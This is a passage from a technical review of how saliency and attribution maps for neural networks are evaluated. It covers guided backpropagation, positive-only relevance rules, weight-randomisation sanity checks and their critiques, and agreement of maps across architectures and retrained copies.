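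Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the clean pictures are largely copies of the input. Their proof starts with a network whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters. A filter with weights $w_i$ responds to a small image patch $y$ if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, and a further weight $V_i$ connects that response to the class logit. Up to scale, the map at that patch is

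$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

where $h(V) = V$ for the ordinary gradient and $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$ for guided backpropagation.

Suppose the patch is $(3, 4)$. The filters that respond to it point in any direction within 90 degrees of $(3, 4)$. They are equally likely to point to either side of it, so their sideways parts cancel and the average filter points along $(3, 4)$. Guided backpropagation gives no filter a negative weight, so its sum points the same way and reproduces the patch. Together, the reproduced patches form an approximate copy of the image. The ordinary gradient weights the filters by the unclipped $V_i$, which is negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. The class affects the map only through $V_i$, and after clipping, $V_i$ has the same average for every class.

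The network needs enough filters to copy the image accurately, and it needs fewer when the filters cover small patches. For colour filters of 3×3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a fully connected network, in which every unit sees the whole image, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

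The proof does not cover trained networks, whose filters are no longer random. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the copy partial, because trained filters let some patches through, such as those with edges, and block others. They tested this on VGG-16, a standard network with 16 layers of weights, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. When they replaced the trained weights in the last, fully connected layers with random ones, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed, even though those layers choose the class. Across 10,000 images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes were much more similar under guided backpropagation than under the ordinary gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but barely affected the guided backpropagation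 map.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more charitably, as representing the input information that the network uses rather than scoring each input's importance. It notes that these methods have helped people find spurious correlations. That is compatible with the experiments on VGG-16, since the trained filters affect which patches appear. But a map that is the same for "panda" and "busby" cannot explain why the network chose one of them.

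### How a chain of positive numbers loses the class

The problem extends well beyond guided backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied explainers that pass "relevance" back through the network under rules of their own. One common rule, used by excitation backpropagation and by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), counts positive contributions only. Let $h_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $[\cdot]^+$ the positive part. Unit $i$ then receives relevance

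$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ij}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{kj}h_k]^+}\; r_j$$

Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. For a whole layer, this means multiplying by a matrix $Z$ with no negative entries. The map for a class is therefore $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$, where $v$ selects that class's logit.

A small example shows the consequence. Suppose there are two classes and every layer has the matrix

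$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The signal for class 0 starts as $(1, 0)$ and the signal for class 1 as $(0, 1)$. After one layer they are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, and after two they are $(0.70, 0.30)$ and $(0.45, 0.55)$. Each layer halves the difference between them. After ten layers both are $(0.60, 0.40)$ to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the two classes have the same map.

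Geometrically, the columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives new columns that are positive mixtures of the old ones, so they stay inside the cone, and it usually narrows with each step. In the limit the cone becomes a single direction $c$, and the product is a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting signal $v$,

$$Cv = (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

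The choice of class now affects only the number $\gamma^{\top}v$, which scales the whole map. Maps are normalised before viewing, which removes this scaling, but a negative value still flips the map's sign. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product converges in this way if the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns.

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. The matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so two signals at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers. The ordinary gradient multiplies matrices with entries of both signs, and Sixt and colleagues found no convergence for it. DeepLIFT also avoids the collapse because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. Guided backpropagation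 fails for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues identified.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with non-negative random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns became identical to within machine precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow convergence because they mix only neighbouring locations. Because convergence requires depth, the small number of layers may help explain why excitation backpropagation still gave partly different maps for the two classes on the three-layer graph networks of Pope and colleagues.

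Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs. Their random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The converging explainers scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Another test replaced the signal from the last layer with random vectors. For almost all the converging explainers, two unrelated vectors ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

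Like contrastivity, the random-logit test assumes that different classes should have different maps. That assumption is fairly safe here, since a class drawn at random from 1,000 will rarely share all its evidence with the correct one. More importantly, the algebra also supports the diagnosis, because it shows that the last layer, which determines the class, can hardly affect the map.

Contrastive excitation backpropagation (c-EB) introduces negative numbers by changing the rule in the final layer. This makes the maps class-sensitive, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the lower layers still converge. If the network had more fully connected layers, the maps would lose their class sensitivity again.

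### Comparing the most and least likely classes

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared two maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for the class that VGG-16 ranked most likely and one for the class it ranked least likely. In one example, these classes were Welsh corgi and black widow spider. For guided and excitation backpropagation, the correlation between the two maps was close to 1 at every layer, which agrees with the findings of Sixt and colleagues.

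Rebuffi and colleagues treat zero correlation as the ideal, because the least likely class is not in the picture and its map should be uninformative. c-EB did best by that standard. Grad-CAM and two other methods that add up signed contributions had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative values to the network itself, which has learned opposite relationships for the two classes.

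If that is right, a correlation of zero is the wrong target. The corgi's face may be strong evidence for "corgi" and against "black widow spider", and accurate signed maps for the two classes would then be negatively correlated. In a two-class network whose class weights are exact opposites, the correlation should be −1. A correlation near 1 is hard to defend for such different classes, so the test is convincing when it rejects one, but it gives little reason to prefer zero to a negative value.

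Rebuffi and colleagues also found that they could improve the score of nearly any explainer by training the network for one small step towards the chosen class before computing the map. The extra step weakens the correlation partly by changing what the map explains, since each class's map then comes from a slightly different network.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Testing classes leaves open whether a map depends on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing this directly. Their weight-randomisation test has three steps:

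1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace some or all of the weights with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Measure how similar the two maps are. High similarity means that the map does not depend on the weights.

In the cascading version, the tester randomises the layers from the top down until nothing learned remains. In the independent version, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained. Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 (a large ImageNet network), which they randomised in 17 stages, and two small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. They measured the similarity of the two maps by SSIM, by the correlation of their edge directions, and by Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the pixels and which they computed on both signed and absolute values.

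The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and their absolute values remained correlated with those of the original maps. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

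Multiplication by the input explains the split. Take an image of four pixels, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and suppose the gradient is $(2, -1, 3, -2)$ before randomisation and $(1, 4, -2, 3)$ afterwards. The gradient × input maps are $(0, 0, 3, -2)$ and $(0, 0, -2, 3)$. The Spearman correlation of their absolute values is 0.78, because both maps give zero to the black pixels. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −1. The zeros are correct, since a pixel that equals the baseline contributes nothing in either network. In a 2018 reply, Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the tester keeps the signs.

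In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. The network memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the explanation methods that fail its tests to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any network. An edge detector's output looks much like a guided backpropagation map and often coincides with the object, so a person who judges by appearance may accept it as an explanation.

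Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation's maps never changed, however many layers they randomised. But Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the original code that kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own version of the test, the maps still stayed nearly the same when the later layers were randomised, as did those of most of the converging explainers. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the early layers but hardly at all on the later ones.

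### Does the choice of task decide who passes?

On a picture of a single digit against a black background, a trained network ought to use the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because nothing else is there. Good maps for both would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses to compare maps. They propose averaging the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over several tasks $t$ in which the image $x$ could occur:

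$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. Adebayo and colleagues had used only ordinary tasks, in which the labelled object fills most of the picture.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In the first, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In the third, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object after training and its maps clearly differed from a random network's,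 so it passed the test, as did the ordinary gradient.

This experiment shows that a failure on a single-object dataset can be due to the dataset, but it does not answer the main criticism of guided backpropagation. Training on the espresso task can change the early filters so that they block baboons, which will also change the map. The experiment does not compare maps for two classes on the same image. If Nie and colleagues are right, requesting a map for "banana" instead of "espresso" from the same network should give nearly the same picture.

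### Why less similarity is not always better

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the weight randomisation test to rank explainers. They first note that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on this test but clearly better than three gradient methods on a deletion test, which replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies.

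Part of the explanation lies in how SSIM works. For each patch, it multiplies a factor that compares the average values of maps $A$ and $B$ by a factor that compares their patterns. The pattern factor is

$$\frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{k + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Two unrelated noise images have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is tiny. An explainer that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would get almost the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for mean squared error. Gradient maps resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, so part of their good score may reflect noise instead of sensitivity to the weights.

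The other part concerns what randomisation leaves in place. Randomising from the top keeps the lower layers as trained until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, no network built on top of them can respond to it, and an accurate map gives the grass zero both times. Large activations tend to survive as well. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random unit, and every activation in one group is at least ten times any activation in the other. Given that the strong group's contribution is positive, the theorem of Binder and colleagues puts the chance that the weak group contributes more at no more than

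$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan 10}{\pi} \approx 3\%$$

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past its weights unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the new logits remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, which was reasonable given how little the output had changed.

The contradiction with the deletion test is weaker evidence than these arguments. On single-object photographs, a map that finds the object scores well on deletion even if it would be identical for another class. The result also changes when the deletion test retrains the network. According to Sixt and colleagues, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly on that version, and both did worse than a random ranking.

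Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's behaviour should change its explanations. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanations at all, not to rank the explainers that pass.

### Revised tests and current practice

Hedström and colleagues revised the test in 2024. One change, which Dembinsky and colleagues describe, averages the result over noisy copies of the input to make it more stable. A second version, the Efficient Model Parameter Randomization Test, no longer compares the two maps directly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies it to satellite and aerial images, gives the formula

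$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

where $\Phi$ is the map, $f$ the trained network, $f_R$ a fully randomised one, and $\xi$ a measure of the map's complexity. If randomisation raises the complexity from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5.

This test answers the objection about noise, since a map that is pure noise for both networks is equally complex each time and scores about zero. Randomising all the weights at once also avoids the problem of trained lower layers. But the test assumes that a trained network should have simpler maps than a random one, which need not be true if the network correctly uses evidence from all over the image. It may also score guided backpropagation too highly. Nie and colleagues found that its map shows every detail of the image in a random network and only some patches in a trained one, so complexity could rise without any sensitivity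 to the class.

Practice in 2025 and 2026 only partly follows the criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and uses the original test only as a complementary diagnostic, but still calls the explainer with the lowest similarity the "best". *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores an explainer by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. This rewards larger changes, so random noise would score very well. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) calls it desirable for maps to "change completely". Most of its correlations are low, but shuffling one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the shuffle changed the network's output.

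*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) follows Binder and colleagues' recommendations for the test more closely. Its maps look like an edge detector's output, so the paper checks whether they depend on training. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps for a trained and a fully random network had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4%. This is good evidence that the explainer does more than detect edges.

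### What passing shows, and when models should agree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. In an extreme case, a program could pass them by seeding a random-number generator with the network's weights and the class number, then returning the resulting noise as its map. The map would explain nothing, even though it is repeatable and changes completely whenever the class or the weights change.

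Sensitivity to the weights is necessary only for weight changes that alter what the network computes. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the output for any input, so implementation invariance requires the map to stay the same. Likewise, maps for two classes need to differ only if the network uses different evidence for them.

Consistency scores reward explainers whose maps agree across models, so they seem to require the opposite of weight randomisation. The table shows the result that three simple cases should get under each kind of score.

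| Explainer | Weight randomisation, ranked by SSIM | Rise in complexity | Agreement between retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edge detector | Worst possible | Zero | Perfect |
| Fresh random noise | Close to the best possible | About zero | None |
| An accurate explainer | Good, with some similarity left | Depends on the networks | High only if the networks use the same evidence |

If retrained networks use the same evidence, an accurate explainer gives them similar maps and gives a random network a different one. An edge detector also gets a perfect consistency score, because it ignores the weights. A high score therefore means little until the tester has also compared the trained networks' maps with a random network's.

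The randomisation test and consistency scores conflict when equally accurate networks use different evidence, as in the earlier example of ears and whiskers. The randomisation test implies that the networks' maps should differ, but a consistency score would penalise the explainer for that difference. Comparing trained networks with random ones cannot show which criterion is right, because both trained networks differ from a random one.

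## Agreement between different architectures: graph networks, chest X-rays and text classifiers

Researchers disagree about whether an explainer should give similar or different maps for networks of different design that solve a task about equally well. Three studies from 2020 each proposed a score related to this question. A study of graph networks measured how much an explainer's accuracy varied across networks. A study of chest X-rays compared the maps directly. A study of text classifiers required similar maps only where the networks' internal activations were similar, and compared maps only between networks of the same design.

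*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, uses "consistency" in yet another sense. It keeps the network fixed and compares explanation maps, partly by SSIM, before and after the radiation dose changes or the image is rotated.

### A steady score or a steady map

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues) uses tasks for which a program can compute the correct map. In four tasks, a network classifies molecules by whether they contain certain chemical groups, such as a benzene ring, or both a fluoride and a carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). The correct map marks the atoms in those groups. In another task, the network predicts a solubility measure computed from a formula with a fixed weight for each type of atom, so those weights are the correct map. Three more tasks use artificial graphs with planted patterns.

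They trained four designs. A GCN passes information between atoms using the atoms' features alone, an MPNN also uses the bonds, a GAT learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour, and Graph Nets adds a vector shared by the whole molecule. They then scored explainers in four ways:

- **Accuracy** is how well a map matches the correct one. For classification, it is the chance that an atom inside the group gets a higher value than an atom outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. If the molecule contains the group twice, finding either copy is enough.
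- **Consistency** is how little the accuracy varies among good networks. For each design they tried 195 combinations of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and kept the top 10% by test performance, all of which exceeded 95%.
- **Faithfulness** is whether accuracy falls when the network gets worse. They damaged the training data by varying amounts and computed the rank correlation between the network's performance and the explainer's accuracy.
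- **Stability** is how little accuracy changes when small edits to a molecule leave its label and the correct atoms as they were.

If $\phi_m$ is the map for network $m$ and $\phi^*$ is the correct map, consistency depends on

$$\mathrm{Var}_{m \,\in\, \text{top } 10\%}\big[\,\text{accuracy}(\phi_m, \phi^*)\,\big]$$

The formula compares each network's map with the correct one, not with other networks' maps. Suppose a molecule has two benzene rings, and one network's map marks the left ring while another's marks the right. Both maps have perfect accuracy, so the variance is zero, yet they have no marked atoms in common. An explainer that returns random numbers also has almost no variance, because its accuracy over many molecules stays near 0.5 for every network. Low variance implies similar maps only when accuracy is high and there is one correct answer.

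Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues define consistency as holding "across high-performing model architectures", but they calculate the variance within each architecture, so differences between a GCN and an MPNN appear only in their separate averages. Dembinsky and colleagues list the study under sensitivity to an explainer's settings, although it varied the networks' settings.

The most accurate explainers were integrated gradients and CAM, which is the weighted sum in Pope and colleagues' Grad-CAM formula before ReLU removes the negative values. These two also varied least, but the evidence for this is weaker, since 37.5% of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant, compared with 90% for accuracy. GCNs had the highest average accuracy, and results for Graph Nets varied greatly. CAM also did best on faithfulness when the damage was shuffled labels.

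All of this assumes that a network that performs well uses the atoms in the correct map. The design of the datasets partly supports this assumption. For a task with two groups, a quarter of the molecules contain both, a quarter contain neither, a quarter contain only the first, and a quarter contain only the second. A network that detected only one group, such as fluoride, would misclassify a quarter of the molecules, so it could not be among the top networks.

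It is less certain which atoms within a group the network uses. Once neighbouring atoms have exchanged information, a carbon's features can record its double bond to an oxygen, so the network can detect the carbonyl from the carbon alone. A map that marked only the carbon would then be faithful, but its accuracy would be 0.75. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) raises this objection more generally, noting that a network may reach the same accuracy with a different combination of features than a human expert would choose.

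The benchmark may contain an example of this, since explanation accuracy declined late in training even though the networks did not overfit. Either the explainers got worse or the networks began relying on other atoms, and scoring against a fixed answer does not distinguish between these possibilities.

The second faithfulness experiment avoids the problem by changing what the network relies on. The labels recorded whether a group P was present, but Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues made P occur together with another group, Q, in a growing share of the training molecules. The networks became better at detecting the pair, though they weren't trained to, and the maps from CAM and integrated gradients increasingly marked both groups. This is better evidence that the maps reflect what the network relies on than low variance would be.

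### Two networks, one chest X-ray

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compares the maps themselves, using 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia. It measures repeatability as the SSIM between maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3, and reproducibility as the SSIM between maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, an image network with a different design. The two designs performed about equally well, ranking a random positive X-ray above a random negative one 89% and 91% of the time for pneumothorax, and 94% and 93% for pneumonia.

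The lower baseline is an SSIM of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. The higher baseline is the agreement between two networks trained to mark the diseased area directly, which was 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia.

No explainer reached 0.5 for reproducibility on pneumothorax, but Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI did on pneumonia. XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them using integrated gradients, had the best repeatability and reproducibility on both datasets but failed the weight-randomisation test on both. The table shows XRAI's agreement scores next to the figures from that test. It also includes SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

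| Maps compared (average SSIM) | XRAI, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained copies of InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.270 |
| Same X-ray, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.487 | 0.754 | 0.184 |
| Same X-ray, trained and fully random InceptionV3 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.253 |
| Different X-rays, one trained InceptionV3 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.315 |

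For pneumothorax, XRAI's map for a trained network was more like its map for a random network (0.814) than its map for another trained copy (0.643). Maps of the same patient from two trained copies were hardly more alike than maps of different patients from one network (0.631), and maps of the same patient from two designs were less alike (0.487). The best reproducibility score is therefore no evidence that the two designs had learned anything in common. The pneumonia results are better, since XRAI's agreement between designs exceeded both comparisons, though it exceeded the random-network comparison only slightly.

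Arun and colleagues suggest that XRAI's scores are high because merging small regions into larger ones evens out the differences between networks. Because XRAI divides the image into regions, two maps of the same X-ray may also share borders whatever the network's weights are, which would explain the high agreement with a random network.

These figures also show why 0.5 is a poor baseline. Maps of unrelated X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.20 for the plain gradient and about 0.65 for XRAI on the pneumonia data, so the same threshold is strict for the gradient and lenient for XRAI. The higher baseline has a different fault, because it comes from networks trained to mark the diseased area. These networks learn from the same marked areas, which pushes them towards the same output, whereas a classifier learns only from "yes" and "no" labels, which don't indicate which part of the image to use.

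Arun and colleagues concede that nothing requires interpretations to be the same across models, but call some robustness across networks an "ideal trait". This assumes that networks which classify about equally well should highlight about the same places. Their discussion of pneumothorax contains a counterexample. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, so a tube in the image suggests the diagnosis, even though much of it may lie outside the diseased area. They mention this as a limitation of their localisation test, but it also affects reproducibility. If InceptionV3 relied on the tube and DenseNet121 on the edge of the collapsed lung, accurate maps of the two networks would disagree. Each reproducibility figure comes from a single pair of networks, so it is hard to know how much the figure would differ for another pair.

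### How a network's design shapes its maps

Two networks can use the same evidence and still get different maps, because the resolution of some explainers depends on the network. Grad-CAM produces one value for each location in a late layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In the X-ray study both designs had a 10 × 10 grid of locations, so resolution did not favour either, but a change in one location altered a visible patch of the map. Other pairs of networks have grids of different sizes, so their Grad-CAM maps differ in resolution.

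The cell size of a Grad-CAM map can distort the measured agreement between networks. Suppose a fine network divides a strip of eight pixels into four cells of two, a coarse network divides it into two cells of four, and both rely only on pixel 3. Grad-CAM marks pixels 3–4 for the fine network and pixels 1–4 for the coarse one, so the maps overlap by only 50% even though the networks use the same evidence. If two coarse networks instead rely on pixel 1 and pixel 4 respectively, both maps mark pixels 1–4 and overlap by 100%. Averaging the finer map down to the coarser grid would remove the false disagreement in the first case, but no processing of the maps can correct the false agreement in the second.

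*Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* shows how large the effect can be. It compares maps from three networks that diagnose drowning from post-mortem CT scans with areas marked by human annotators. The median overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.48 for AlexNet, 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.14 for InResV2. InResV2's coarse maps covered everything the annotators had marked, but 86% of the highlighted area lay outside those marks. Based on these medians, an InResV2 map is about seven times as large as an AlexNet map. Even if the larger map contained the smaller one, their overlap could not be much above 0.14.

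Transformers add other patterns. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explainers on eight networks, one convolutional and seven with transformer designs. In the Swin transformer, patches exchange information only within local windows, which can leave marks along the window borders in gradient maps. Two Swin networks could share such marks whatever they had learned, while a convolutional network would have none. Two of the 13 explainers need an attention matrix that only one of the seven transformers provides, so their results mostly cannot be compared across designs.

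Nishankar and colleagues also found that rankings of explainers on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, gave very stable maps that located objects poorly. Anyone who claims that an explainer is good therefore needs to specify the kind of network.

The input encoding can also affect agreement in chemistry, where one molecule can be written as several equivalent graphs that differ in the order and number of their nodes. *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants* (2026) reports that explanations can rank the same atoms differently across these graphs, and that agreement drops further for an architecture that gathers more context from around each atom than for a simpler one. Some disagreement between two architectures may therefore come from how each responds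 to the encoding.

### Asking for agreement only where networks reason alike

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reject the premise of the X-ray study. They point out that similar predictions can come from different reasoning and expect networks with different designs to reason differently, so their score, rationale consistency, compares only networks of the same design. For each design, they used five networks trained from different random starting weights and five untrained networks with random weights.

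For two copies $M_s$ and $M_p$ and a text $x_i$, they compute the distance $D$ between the networks' internal activations and the distance between the two maps $\omega$. The score is the Spearman correlation of these distances over the test texts:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Spearman}_i\Big(D\big(M_s(x_i), M_p(x_i)\big),\; D\big(\omega^{M_s}_{x_i}, \omega^{M_p}_{x_i}\big)\Big)$$

An explainer scores well on this metric if its maps are close when the activations are close and far apart when the activations are far apart. An edge detector cannot score well on this metric, although it gets a perfect score for plain agreement.

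The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether a film review is positive, and whether a tweet is positive. The three architectures were a CNN, which scans short runs of words; an LSTM, which reads words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones; and the transformer BERT. Each cell below gives the correlations for sentence pairs, reviews and tweets.

| Explainer | CNN | LSTM | Transformer |
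|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of each word's gradient) | 0.82 / 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.13 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.41 / 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.79 / 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.18 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.27 / 0.11 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.79 / 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.26 |
| Occlusion (blanking one word at a time) | 0.73 / 0.53 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.34 / 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 0.00 / 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / −0.04 / 0.00 |

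No explainer scores best in every setting. Atanasova and colleagues write that occlusion is best for the LSTM on all three tasks, but in their own figures it scores highest only on reviews. Scores are mostly highest for the CNN and lowest for the transformer. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that explainers may work less well on large, complex networks, which fits the good results for the simple GCN on molecules.

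There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, for the CNN on film reviews, random numbers score 0.43, so occlusion's 0.53 is only slightly better than chance. The random score may be high because the reviews are long and vary in length, which could increase both distances at once, but tweets also vary in length and show no such effect. Second, a gradient method gives each word a vector, which the tester has to reduce to one number. For the CNN on sentence pairs, gradient × input scores 0.82 if that number is the vector's magnitude and 0.14 if it is the average of the vector's entries, in which positive and negative values cancel.

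This score assumes that networks with similar activations compute their answers in similar ways. That premise is weaker and more plausible than the premise that equally good networks should have similar maps, but it can also fail. If the earlier models $f(x) = x_1$ (ears) and $g(x) = x_2$ (whiskers) each compute their answer in one hidden unit, the two units have the same activation on every photograph in which ears and whiskers occur together. The distance between the networks is then zero, even though the correct maps, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, are as far apart as they can be. The distance doesn't reflect this difference because activations measure only how strongly a unit responds, not which feature it responds to.

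The opposite error, finding a difference where there is none, is also possible. If two networks are identical except that two hidden units have swapped places, their activations might be $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which differ greatly when compared unit by unit. Averaging over the units first removes this error, but it also makes $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ look the same.

Trained copies probably resemble each other more than they resemble untrained ones, both in their activations and in their maps. If a score pools trained-trained pairs with trained-untrained pairs, much of an explainer's correlation could come from separating trained networks from untrained ones, which the weight-randomisation test already checks.

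### When the question is about the task

Dembinsky and colleagues warn that different architectures may learn distinct but valid rationales. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) provide a likely example in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images with human ratings. Several architectures predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the highest correlation that the noise in the ratings allows. The VGG networks did so mainly by tracking image quality, which is related to authenticity but distinct from it. A VGG explanation map that differs from those of other architectures may therefore correctly show what VGG relies on.

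Among the remaining designs, the maps usually agreed between retrained copies of the same design but only weakly between different designs. Some of the agreement between copies is unsurprising, because they shared frozen image features and retraining changed only a small final part. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that the maps are weak evidence about which cues people use.

They used the networks to answer a question about human judgment. The case for cross-architecture agreement is strongest for questions of this kind. A chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule makes it toxic has little use for a quirk of one network. A ring of atoms is more likely to carry real information about toxicity if networks of several designs depend on it than if only one does. But an engineer who has to repair a particular network needs to know about its quirks, because one of them may be the fault.

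Even for the chemist, agreement supports the finding only if the explainer does not give random networks the same map. Disagreement does not refute the finding, because the networks may have picked different clues that are both real, like ears and whiskers. In that case, low agreement means that the data contain more than one sufficient clue, and it is no reason to mark down the explainer.

A chemist or clinician can also test a finding on a second network without comparing maps. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a method from 2020 that takes the features highlighted for one network, alters them in the input, and measures how another network's output changes. The second network needs no map, so the resolution problem doesn't arise on its side. The test still can't show whether a finding reflects the disease or the dataset. If both networks learned from the same X-rays, erasing the chest tube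 could lower the score for pneumothorax in both. The clinician would need images taken before treatment to find out whether either network can recognise the disease itself.

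## Agreement between retrained copies of one network

Grad-CAM can produce different maps for networks of different design just because it divides the image more coarsely for one than for the other. This source of disagreement disappears when the networks share one architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their training data or the examples in their training set. Any remaining disagreement comes from what the copies learned or from the explainer. Watson and colleagues count every systematic difference between copies as inconsistency. Fel and colleagues also consider whether the copies made the same prediction.

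### Telling two copies apart

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how easily a simple classifier can identify which of two copies a map came from. They computed maps of the same test images for copy $a$ and copy $b$, then trained a logistic regression to identify the copy from the map. If its accuracy is $M_{(a,b)}$, the separability $S$ of the pair and the consistency $C$ of the architecture are

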